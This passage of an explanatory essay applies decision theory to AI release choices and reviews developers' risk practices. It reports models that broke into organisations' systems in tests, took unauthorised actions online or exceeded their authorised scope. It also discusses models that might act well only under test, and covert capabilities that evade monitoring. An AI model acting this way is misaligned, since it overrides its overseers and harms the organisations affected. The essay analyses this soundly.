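The worked calculation assumed no failures. With one failure in 1,000 tests, the worst-case posterior mean rises to 1, even if φ is 99.9%. The assessor never ruled out a harm rate of zero, so the worst-case prior can put all of φ there. A system with a harm rate of zero can't fail a test, so the failure eliminates that part of the prior. The remaining probability can be arbitrarily close to a harm rate of 1, because the assessor didn't rule that out either.

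Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of stated ranges, with or without failures, when the assessor wants to know whether the software will handle a given number of future uses. They argue that it is misguided to complain about an answer this extreme, because the answer shows that the assessor's statements were too weak to exclude it. To avoid such an answer, the assessor needs at least three ranges, so that some probability lies in a low range that excludes zero.

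For example, suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance to harm rates up to 0.0001, 75% to rates between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and 15% to anything higher. After one failure, the pessimist puts the 75% at the bottom of its range, 0.0001, and the 15% at about 0.0025. The worst-case posterior mean is then about 0.00085, so the developer can still release the system.

The extra caution still requires many more tests. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the goal is to show that software has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 uses without failure. A uniform prior requires 4,602 clean tests. Replacing that prior with three statements that agree with it raises the requirement to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the statements' ranges begin and end. After one failure, the uniform prior requires 9,229 tests in total, and the conservative method requires at least 52,000.

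### A pessimistic choice among theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to an AI agent's individual actions. Before each action, a separate safeguard estimates the chance of harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. The safeguard uses many theories of how the world works, each with a posterior probability and its own estimate of the chance of harm. An ordinary Bayesian would average these estimates, weighted by the theories' posterior probabilities, but if the correct theory has a low probability, its high estimate may hardly affect the average.

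One method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. There is a theorem that if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, this prediction will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. In the worked case, with even prior odds and 1,000 clean tests, the theory that the system is good has the larger product, so the method predicts a harm rate of 0.0002. If the system is bad, the true rate is 20 times higher.

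A second method doesn't need independent observations. It keeps every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones, then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, this prediction is never below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's posterior has at most a probability *δ* of ever falling below *δ* times its prior.

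With even prior odds, a 95% guarantee in the worked case requires *α* to be just under 2.5%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the posterior probability that the system is bad is 2.2%, so the method drops that possibility and allows release. A 98% guarantee requires *α* to be just under 1%. The method then keeps the possibility that the system is bad, predicts a harm rate of 0.004 and withholds release until about 1,207 tests have passed without a failure. Because the guarantee covers all times, the developer may check the results after every test and stop at any point, which an ordinary confidence bound doesn't allow.

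The guarantee depends on the true theory having a positive prior probability. If the developer considers only the good and bad systems, but the actual system behaves well only during tests, the guarantee doesn't apply. Adding more theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but leaves less prior probability for each. With a million equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee requires *α* to be below 1 in 20 million, so the safeguard would keep theories that the evidence makes extremely improbable. Someone choosing *α* also needs a lower bound on the true theory's prior probability, without knowing which theory is true.

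Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguards in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards. If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the game "exploded" and ended. The 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards were equally probable at the start. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. With a very small *α*, the second safeguard blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With *α* close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as ordinary Bayesian averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. They list limiting the safeguard's excessive caution as an open problem.

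### When the model of the tests is wrong

All of these methods can fail if they assume the wrong link between test results and the harm rate. Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be correlated. They find that if the assessor isn't confident enough before testing, a long run of tests without failures will eventually reduce confidence in the system.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 95% chance that tests are independent and the harm rate is 0.0005. The assessor gives the other 5% to the possibility that test results are perfectly correlated, with a 90% chance that all tests pass and a 10% chance that all fail. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of perfect correlation rises from 5% to 7%, and after 10,000 it is 88%. This is because a system with independent failures at a rate of 0.0005 would rarely pass 10,000 tests in a row, while a perfectly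 correlated one would do so 90% of the time. The assessor could avoid this conclusion by giving some probability to much lower harm rates, but would need evidence for them.

In *You've Got to Be Efficient*, Adusumilli (2026) allows every possible prior and lets the model of the data be wrong by a limited amount. In his example, an official must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial only in Pennsylvania. A larger trial there would not show whether patients elsewhere respond differently. The official considers every model within a certain distance of the assumed one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and chooses the rule that does best in the worst case. If the distance is set to zero, this is Wald's minimax.

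He proves that this is the same as minimax with an "exponentially tilted" loss, which gives large losses extra weight. A simple version averages *e* raised to the power of the loss and then takes the logarithm. Under "release if no test fails", a bad system's average regret is 0.05, but the tilted figure is 0.30 because it allows for the possibility that the model is wrong and a lucky pass is much more common than 1.8%.

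Adusumilli's main result is that, in large samples, the tilt doesn't change the best way to estimate a quantity or decide whether to approve a treatment. The official should act as if the model were correct, however wrong it might be. He explains that the model's possible errors and the losses are both symmetric, so a rule that leans in one direction can only do worse.

That reassurance doesn't apply to the worked case, where a good system and a bad one differ by only a few failures and one mistake is worse than the other. Under ordinary minimax regret for the two kinds of system, the developer releases after a clean record, and about 26% of the time after one failure. With the tilt just described, the developer releases a little over 90% of the time after a clean record and never after a failure. A developer may also fear specifically that the system fails more often in real use than in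 tests, and a limit that treats errors in all directions alike doesn't express this well.

### Who chooses the set?

Someone has to choose the set of priors too, so critics of subjective priors can make the same complaint about it. The developer whose convenient beta prior allowed release after ten clean tests could instead report only that prior's probability of a harm rate below 0.0005, about 93%. Conservative Bayesian inference would then require about 56 clean tests, which is better than ten, but a bad system would still pass them all 80% of the time.

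The usual reply is that a regulator can examine one stated probability more easily than a whole distribution. The regulator can ask what evidence supports a figure of 93%, and a developer with no record of similar systems would struggle to answer. Conservative Bayesian inference removes assumptions that an assessor adds for mathematical convenience, but it can't correct an unjustified statement that the assessor makes on purpose.

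### Data that widen the range

New evidence can also make a set of priors less informative. Suppose an assessor says there is exactly a 10% chance that the harm rate is above 0.0005, and nothing more. After 1,000 clean tests, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. After a single failure, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Every possible test result turns the exact probability into a range, so the assessor knows before testing that the answer will become less precise.

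A defender can reply that the original 10% only looked precise. If all of that probability was on a harm rate of 0.0006, a clean record hardly changes it, but if all of it was on rates near 1, the same record eliminates it. The 10% figure hid this difference until the tests revealed it. Salako and Muhammad show that dividing the harm rates into ever finer ranges, with a probability for each, brings the worst case towards the ordinary Bayesian answer. The assessor can therefore get a more precise answer, but only by defending more of these probabilities.

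### Plans that change after the data

A Bayesian with one prior makes the same decision whether they choose a rule before the tests or an action after them. With a set of priors, the two decisions can conflict. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the harm rate is at most 0.0005 and specifies nothing else about the prior. Before testing, "release if at most one test fails" has a worst-case average loss of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for "release if no test fails", so the assessor plans to release even if one test fails. If one test then fails, the worst-case posterior mean harm rate is 1, and the assessor wants to withhold.

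The conflict arises because the worst prior changes. Before testing, the pessimist uses the single prior that is worst for the rule across all possible results. That prior puts 90% probability on 0.0005 and 10% on about 0.0024, and under it a system with one failure is still worth releasing. After the failure, the pessimist can switch to a prior chosen for that result alone.

A regulator could publish the rule in advance and keep to it, as the original form of Γ-minimax and the Hodges–Lehmann rule both assume. This keeps the lower figure of 0.63, but the regulator may have to release a system that it no longer considers safe. A regulator that decides after seeing the data avoids this problem, but in practice it ends up following "release if no test fails", which has the higher figure of 0.74.

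Better statements can sometimes remove the conflict between the plan and the later calculation. The assessor who divided the harm rates into three ranges would also plan to release after at most one failure. After one failure, that assessor's worst-case posterior mean is 0.00085, so releasing is still the right choice. After two failures, withholding is the right choice under both the plan and the later calculation.

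## When is it better to test further or release in stages?

A developer who sees one failure in 1,000 tests could run more tests, release the system to a few users first, or limit what it can do, instead of releasing it to everyone or withholding it for good. More tests and small releases both provide information but delay full release. Restrictions prevent some of the harm but also remove some of the system's benefits.

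### Wald's sequential test

In the worked case, the developer decides after exactly 1,000 tests. With Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester checks the evidence after each test and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The tester first chooses two harm rates to tell apart, here 0.0002 and 0.004, and an acceptable error rate for each, here 5%.

The tester then tracks the probability of the test record if the system is good, divided by its probability if the system is bad. This ratio starts at 1. A clean test multiplies it by 0.9998/0.996, or about 1.0038, and a failure divides it by 20. The tester accepts the system if the ratio reaches 19 (which is 0.95/0.05) and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

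Without any failures, the ratio reaches 19 after 774 tests. A failure on the first test lowers it to 1/20, and a failure on any of the first 14 tests ends the testing with rejection. If the first failure comes later, testing continues, but the system needs about 787 more clean tests to make up for it.

The actual error rates differ from the nominal 5% because one failure can take the ratio well past the lower limit. The test accepts about 5.2% of bad systems and rejects about 1.5% of good ones. On average, it takes about 890 tests for a good system and 500 for a bad one. Wald's formulas, which *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) uses as a benchmark, don't account for this overshoot and give averages of 826 and 324. A tester using a fixed number of tests would need 1,185, with one failure allowed, to keep both error rates below 5%.

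Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no procedure with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer tests on average at either of the two chosen harm rates. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the theorem and analyses how far the evidence overshoots the stopping threshold. But the error rates apply only at those two harm rates. A system with a harm rate of 0.002, twice the break-even rate, would still pass about 31% of the time.

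*Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) also warns that minimizing the number of tests for given error rates may be the wrong aim. In the worked case, releasing a bad system causes a much larger loss than withholding a good one, and the 5% error rates don't reflect that difference.

### Stopping when the results look good

A developer might instead recalculate the ordinary 95% upper confidence bound after every test and release the system once the bound falls below 0.001. This invalidates the 95% guarantee, which assumes the developer fixed the number of tests in advance.

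A system exactly at the break-even harm rate of 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure, which would lead to release. If it fails once, the developer can keep testing and release it at about 4,740 tests if it has still failed only once, or at about 6,290 if it has failed twice. By about 9,200 tests, the chance that the bound has fallen below 0.001 at some point is about 12%, and this chance would approach 100% if testing never ended. It grows because each check gives the system another chance to pass by luck, and the developer stops only when it passes.

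A Bayesian calculates the posterior in the same way under any stopping rule that depends only on the recorded results. The probability of a test record includes the probability that the developer would stop there, but under such a rule that probability is the same at every harm rate, so it cancels out of Bayes' theorem. It would not cancel if the developer stopped because of something they knew but left out of the record.

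*On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bayesian methods can also handle losses that change after someone sees the data. But these methods can't guarantee an error rate without relying on the prior.

### E-values

E-values provide such a guarantee even if the developer checks the results after every test. They are the payoffs from imaginary bets that Andrews and Chen use in their second kind of certificate. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true.

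To test the hypothesis that the system is bad, we can use the same ratio as in Wald's test. If the system is bad, the average multiplier for the next test is

0.996 × (0.9998/0.996) + 0.004 × (0.0002/0.004) = 0.9998 + 0.0002 = 1.

After 500 clean tests, the e-value is 6.71. A clean result on the next test raises it to 6.74, while a failure lowers it to 0.34.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains why this permits constant checking. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the running e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A developer who releases when the e-value reaches 20, which takes 787 clean tests, therefore releases at most 5% of bad systems, however often they check the results.

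A regulator may want protection against every harm rate at or above break-even, not just 0.004. Betting on a harm rate of 0.0002 against one of 0.001 provides this, because the bet loses more on average at higher harm rates. The table compares the number of tests this requires with the number required for an ordinary bound.

| Failures | Tests needed if the number is fixed in advance | Tests needed if the developer checks after every test |
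|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,743 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 5,750 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | about 7,770 |

A developer who checks the results constantly needs more tests to pass with the same number of failures, but can continue after a failure without losing the guarantee. A good system will eventually pass this way, after about 6,260 tests on average, whereas it has only a 55% chance of passing under a fixed plan of 2,995 tests.

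The bet has to suit the system's harm rate, though. A system with a harm rate of 0.0005 is safe enough to release, but over a long run with this bet, its failures would slightly more than cancel the growth from its clean tests. Ramdas and Wang address this by averaging several bets aimed at different rates, since an average of e-values is also an e-value.

Different organisations can also combine their evidence. If a developer's 500 clean tests look promising, a regulator could decide to run 300 more. If these are also clean, their e-value is 3.13, and multiplying it by the developer's 6.71 gives 21, enough for release under the first rule. This works even though the regulator ran the tests only because of the developer's results. But Ramdas and Wang warn that no method can correct for someone removing failures from the record or reporting only the best of several batches.

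### New kinds of failure

Developers can often fix a failure once they have seen it, so they may care more about failures that testing hasn't revealed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the next use will produce a new kind of failure. The classic method, Good–Turing estimation, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of tests. For example, if five kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 0.5%.

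This probability falls as testing reveals more kinds of failure. Li and colleagues therefore start a new series of bets at each test and combine them into an upper bound that the developer can check at any time. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than a standard bound corrected for repeated checking, and even tighter than a standard bound that is valid for only one check.

The method assumes that tests are typical of real use or differ from it in a known way. It also requires someone to judge whether each failure is new. A system with a low bound could still have a high harm rate if it keeps failing in one familiar way. The developer has to fix that failure too, and the fix could introduce new kinds of failure.

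### What another batch is worth

These methods control errors but don't measure whether more testing is worthwhile. The value of information is the expected loss from the best action now minus the expected loss if the developer sees new results before choosing the best action. It doesn't include the cost of getting the results.

The table gives this value for 1,000 more tests, starting with even odds between the good and bad systems.

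| Results so far | Probability that the system is bad | Best action now | Value of 1,000 more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 50% | Withhold | 0.30 |
| 1,000 tests, no failure | 2.2% | Release | 0.05 |
| 1,000 tests, one failure | 31% | Withhold | 0.46 |
| One test, which failed | 95% | Withhold | 0 |

In the second row, the developer would still release if at most two of the next 1,000 tests failed. About 76% of bad systems and 0.1% of good ones would fail more often than that. Withholding a bad system saves 3, and withholding a good one costs 0.8, so the value is

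0.022 × 0.76 × 3 − 0.978 × 0.001 × 0.8 ≈ 0.05.

Further testing is worth most when the next results could easily change the decision, as in the third row. In the last row, even 1,000 clean tests would leave a 31% chance that the system is bad, so the developer would withhold it whatever the results. But 2,000 more tests would be worth about 0.03, because they could change the decision. Wald's test with 5% error rates would already have stopped.

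### When delay is worth its cost

The developer has to compare this value with the expected loss from waiting. After 1,000 clean tests, releasing has an expected loss of 0.28 and withholding has a loss of 1, so delay adds substantially to the expected loss. If we ignore the cost of the tests themselves, another 1,000 are worthwhile only if they take less than about 6% of the system's useful life, or about 23 days for a system that people will use for a year.

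After one failure in 1,000 tests, the developer would withhold the system anyway, so further testing causes no extra delay. The developer pays only for the tests, so the case for continuing is much stronger.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) makes a similar argument for AI regulation, based on the ratio of the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology to the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. A regulator should block the technology if this ratio is low enough, allow it if the ratio is high enough, and wait and monitor in between. A regulatory sandbox, which limits how long a trial lasts and how many people it affects, can bring a technology into this middle range. But if the evidence can't distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, the middle range disappears and there is no reason to wait.

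### Release that cannot be undone

The comparison changes if the developer can withdraw the system later. Suppose that after 1,000 clean tests, the developer could learn which kind of system it has by either testing further or monitoring real use, and that both methods would take 5% of the system's useful life.

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release now and never withdraw | 0.28 |
| Withhold while testing, then decide | 0.26 |
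| Release now, monitor, and withdraw if bad | 0.22 |

If the developer can withdraw the model, the best plan is to release and monitor it. The developer could use methods that allow constant checking. *E-valuator* (2025) notes that researchers have already applied such methods to the risks of deployed models. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, so the best plan is to test further.

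Being able to withdraw a system doesn't always justify releasing it early. With even odds and no test results yet, the expected loss is 0.68 for releasing and monitoring, compared with 0.62 for testing first. Withdrawal also prevents only future failures, so it would not undo the damage if a single failure helped someone start an epidemic.

### A trial before the main decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this choice in two periods in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In the first period, a regulator either permits full release or limits the system to a trial group. In the second, the regulator uses the trial's results to approve the system for everyone or withdraw it.

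The regulator permits immediate release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, including harm to people other than the user. Otherwise, the size of the trial depends on how useful the information would be later and how much harm each extra user is likely to cause now. The chance of learning something rises with the number of users, quickly at first and then more slowly.

In the worked case before any tests, the odds that the system is good are even. Releasing it to everyone has an expected loss 1.1 greater than withholding it, while knowing whether it is good would reduce the expected loss in the second period by 0.4. We assume that both periods matter equally and that a trial either reveals whether the system is good, with probability equal to the square root of the share of people in it, or reveals nothing. The best trial then includes about 3.3% of people and has an 18% chance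 of revealing the truth.

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider taxes on harm. These fail when developers are more optimistic than the regulator, because they expect to pay little tax. The regulator could adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, but developers would then have a reason to misreport them. Limits on the number of users avoid this problem and achieve the best outcome in the model.

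"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. A regulator who is too pessimistic would require trials for systems that should go straight to release. The model also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users and that trials have no fixed cost. Without a fixed cost, it is always worth trying even a very risky system on a few people in the model, which would be poor advice if one user could cause a catastrophe.

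Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then approves systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest. This case does not cover a reversible trial before an irreversible full release, where early information can be especially valuable.

### Limiting what the system may decide

Releasing a system to fewer people reduces its benefits and harms by the same proportion. Restrictions can improve this trade-off if they reduce harms by a larger proportion than benefits. For example, a restricted version might keep 75% of the system's benefits but cause only 25% as many serious failures.

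| Option | Loss, good system | Loss, bad system | Probability of a bad system at which this option is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.20 | 4.00 | Below 3.5% |
| Restricted release | 0.30 | 1.25 | 3.5% to 74% |
| Release to 10% of users | 0.92 | 1.30 | Never, unless it provides information |
| Withhold | 1.00 | 1.00 | Above 74% |

With the restricted version available, a developer who has seen one failure in 1,000 tests no longer needs to withhold the system entirely.

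*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies restrictions on an AI that might be working against its designer. In its main example, the AI chooses which patients receive a treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient if it helps, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 for leaving the patient untreated. The designer knows the average success rate in each group of patients, but only the AI knows how other information predicts success. The AI is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed.

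The designer takes a weighted average of the best case, in which the AI is aligned and its information is as useful as possible, and the worst case, in which the AI is opposed and its information allows the most harm. The designer does this without assigning probabilities to the possibilities, and can limit how many patients the AI treats and how informative its data are.

Suppose treatment would help 4/9 of patients. If the AI with unrestricted information treats 4/9 of patients, the payoff is 4/9 in the best case and −4/9 in the worst. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 gets a weighted payoff of −1/9, so they would do better to treat nobody.

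Now suppose the designer allows only data that never put a patient's chance of benefiting below one third. The AI can still identify patients who will benefit but can no longer identify those who certainly won't. If it treats one patient in six, the payoff is 1/6 in the best case and −1/18 in the worst, or 1/36 overall, so using the AI is now worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Liang show that when the AI's information is unrestricted, every improvement in the best case makes the worst case worse by the same amount. Limiting the number of patients changes how much the designer relies on the AI but doesn't change this trade-off. Limiting the AI's information can improve the trade-off. A cautious designer should rely on the AI first in groups where treatment helps about half of patients, because limiting information protects best there.

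These results depend on the designer knowing how informative the data could be, but a capable AI might infer more from the data than the designer expected. The model also covers only one decision, so the designer learns nothing about the AI's alignment from its behaviour. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that in a model with repeated decisions, delegating to the AI early could provide this information, at the risk of early harm.

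### What a small release cannot reveal

A small release may involve too few uses to reveal rare failures. If a system fails seriously in an average of 1 in a million uses, and 1,000 people use it 100 times each, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing a serious failure. At the same rate, a billion uses after full release would produce about 1,000 serious failures.

Some harms also take time or many users to appear. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, short-term harm can differ from long-term harm, so some uncertainty remains after a trial. A trial with a few hundred users can't show how a system affects an election, or what happens when millions of copies interact. The people a developer invites to a trial may differ from those who later try to misuse the system.

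Delegating work to an AI system early, as a trial, reveals misalignment only if a misaligned system behaves badly during the trial. A system that could tell a small release from a large one might behave well until it had more users or more authority. Good behaviour in the trial, like good behaviour in tests, might then not continue after a wider release. Enlarging the trial would help only if the system no longer recognised it as a trial.

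## How do developers and regulators decide now?

AI developers already release systems in stages and with restrictions. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone but blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a break-even harm rate for release decisions. Both rely on a few practices that each resemble a procedure from decision theory. The matches in this table are an interpretation, since the companies describe their policies in their own terms.

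| Practice | Closest procedure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A cut-off on test results | The tests measure what a model can do, not how often it causes harm |
| "We cannot rule out danger" | Confidence-bound rule | There is no stated confidence level |
| Rating a risk "very low" or "low" | A subjective posterior | The belief has no number |
| Cost-benefit statement | Bayes rule | Neither the losses nor the probabilities have numbers |
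| Marginal risk | Any rule, with a different loss from withholding | The loss depends on what other developers do |

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, has four, covering help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new and far deadlier ones, opportunities for a model to sabotage an organisation that relies on it, and the automation of research. Anthropic thinks a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed one.

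A model's ability is only a proxy for harm. Getting from an ability threshold to a harm rate would require estimates of how many people will try to misuse the model, how often they will get past its safeguards, and how much the model's help will matter to them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but it released the model with filters meant to block that help. Whether the release is acceptable therefore depends mostly on how well the filters work.

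Filters also protect only when they are switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that exchanges with its contractors had gone unfiltered for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The threshold did not protect against this lapse because it applies to the model, not to the organisation running it.

Anthropic has since reworded two of the four thresholds. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new wording on automated research harder to follow but acceptable. He is less happy with the wording on new biological weapons, which now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other ways it might help. He also expects any leading developer to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be just as willing to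 treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold when it technically has not.

Wald's decision rules are fixed in advance, so they can't be changed in this way. Suppose a developer in the worked case promises to release only if no test fails, then sees one failure and decides not to count it. If it would always ignore a single failure, its real rule is "release if at most one test fails", and its average loss for a bad system is 1.27, not the 1.05 it would be under the rule it promised. Some changes to a threshold are improvements, but an outsider can tell which ones only if the developer explains the change before it knows how the next model has scored.

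### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that OpenAI slowed the release of its GPT-6 Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the higher of two levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, before release, a model at the lower level, "High", needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

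"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe. The cautious tester in the worked case did the same, but also set a 5% significance level. Without a level, "cannot rule out" could describe a 1% chance or a 60% chance. Taken literally, it would apply to every model, since no finite number of tests excludes a danger completely.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, and it began a limited release two days later instead of withholding the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Decision theory gives some support to this choice. In the earlier example with a restricted version, restricted release was best if the probability of a bad system was between 3.5% and 74%. A developer who is very unsure about the danger may therefore still know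 enough to choose restriction, provided the restrictions work as well as the example assumes.

Anthropic, by contrast, judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold for new biological weapons, and said it held this judgement "with some uncertainty". Under a strict "cannot rule out" standard, that uncertainty alone would have been enough to treat the model as crossing the threshold. The choice of standard may make little practical difference here, because the generally available version kept its predecessor's biological safeguards, but it would matter more if crossing the threshold meant a halt.

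Later in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This decision looks more like the worked case than the first Astra decision does, because testers saw the system fail and the developer withheld it. Outsiders would need the numbers of tests and failures to know which cut-off the decision resembles.

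### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's policy also requires regular Risk Reports, which assess the company's models and safeguards together. The first *Risk Report*, from February 2026, rated the risk from automated research as "very low" because Anthropic's most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to do the research by itself.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the evidence for this judgement in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer show that it fell short. The judgement rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer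 staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

That answer is too coarse to support a decision. In the worked case, a Bayesian withholds the system if the probability that it is bad is above 21%. An employee who thinks the probability is 5% and one who thinks it is 45% would tick the same box, even though only the first estimate favours release. If the harm is a catastrophe, the threshold is far lower and the survey is even less informative. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

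Five of the 16 participants at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure and treats the follow-up as a minor issue. I would give it more weight, because asking again only when an answer is worrying can correct mistakenly worrying answers but leaves mistakenly reassuring ones in place.

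The survey's wording may have influenced answers in the same direction. Its title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and the table with the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that full automation was the right thing to ask about, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if a model ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

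Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. In its summary of the review (2026), METR explains that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The second kind of evidence exists only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it can confirm that the decision turned out well, but nobody could have used it to make the decision.

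### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". In April, it assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, its system card for Mythos 5 said "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section, and Anthropic (2026) later corrected the summary to "very low". The August *Risk Report* then raised the rating to "low".

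The August argument concerns misalignment, which means roughly that a model's internal workings lead it towards behaviour that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic divides it into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. As Mowshowitz sets out the argument, the harm from each kind is the product of

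probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent.

Adding up the three products gives an expected loss, so the structure is Bayesian. But Anthropic gives its estimates in words, so the products can't be calculated. It considers the second kind of misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks that harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If those phrases mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of preventing the harm, the expected loss is 0.4% of the potential harm. If they mean 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%. Both readings seem fair to me, yet the second gives an expected loss about six times as large.

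The argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to scheme or act without leaving signs that Anthropic's monitoring would pick up. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose three safeguards each miss a problem 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it once in 1,000 times. If there is a 5% chance that a model can hide from all of them at once, the chance that all three miss it is at least 5%. Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now. He disagrees with the claim about mitigating the second kind of misalignment, because Anthropic is unlikely to have fixed a problem that testing failed to find.

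Anthropic reasoned that these claims still implied a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" out of caution because some recent incidents had made it less certain. Models in its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic did not notice the break-ins until it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI. This weakens the claim that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model.

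Anthropic presents the higher rating as an extra margin on top of the argument, but a Bayesian would reach it without adding a margin, because a Bayesian risk estimate includes the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 20 if it is flawed. If the incidents raise the probability of a flaw from 1% to 5%, the overall chance of catastrophe rises from about 0.06% to 0.26%, even though the argument itself has not changed.

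The effect of the new rating is less clear. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two and a half weeks later and repeated the "low" rating in the model's system card. For the ratings to serve as a decision rule, readers would need to know which rating would lead Anthropic to withhold a model.

METR also reviewed this part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. METR reached much the same verdict on the survey. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators, and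 METR expects different terms next time.

### Costs, benefits and the company's future

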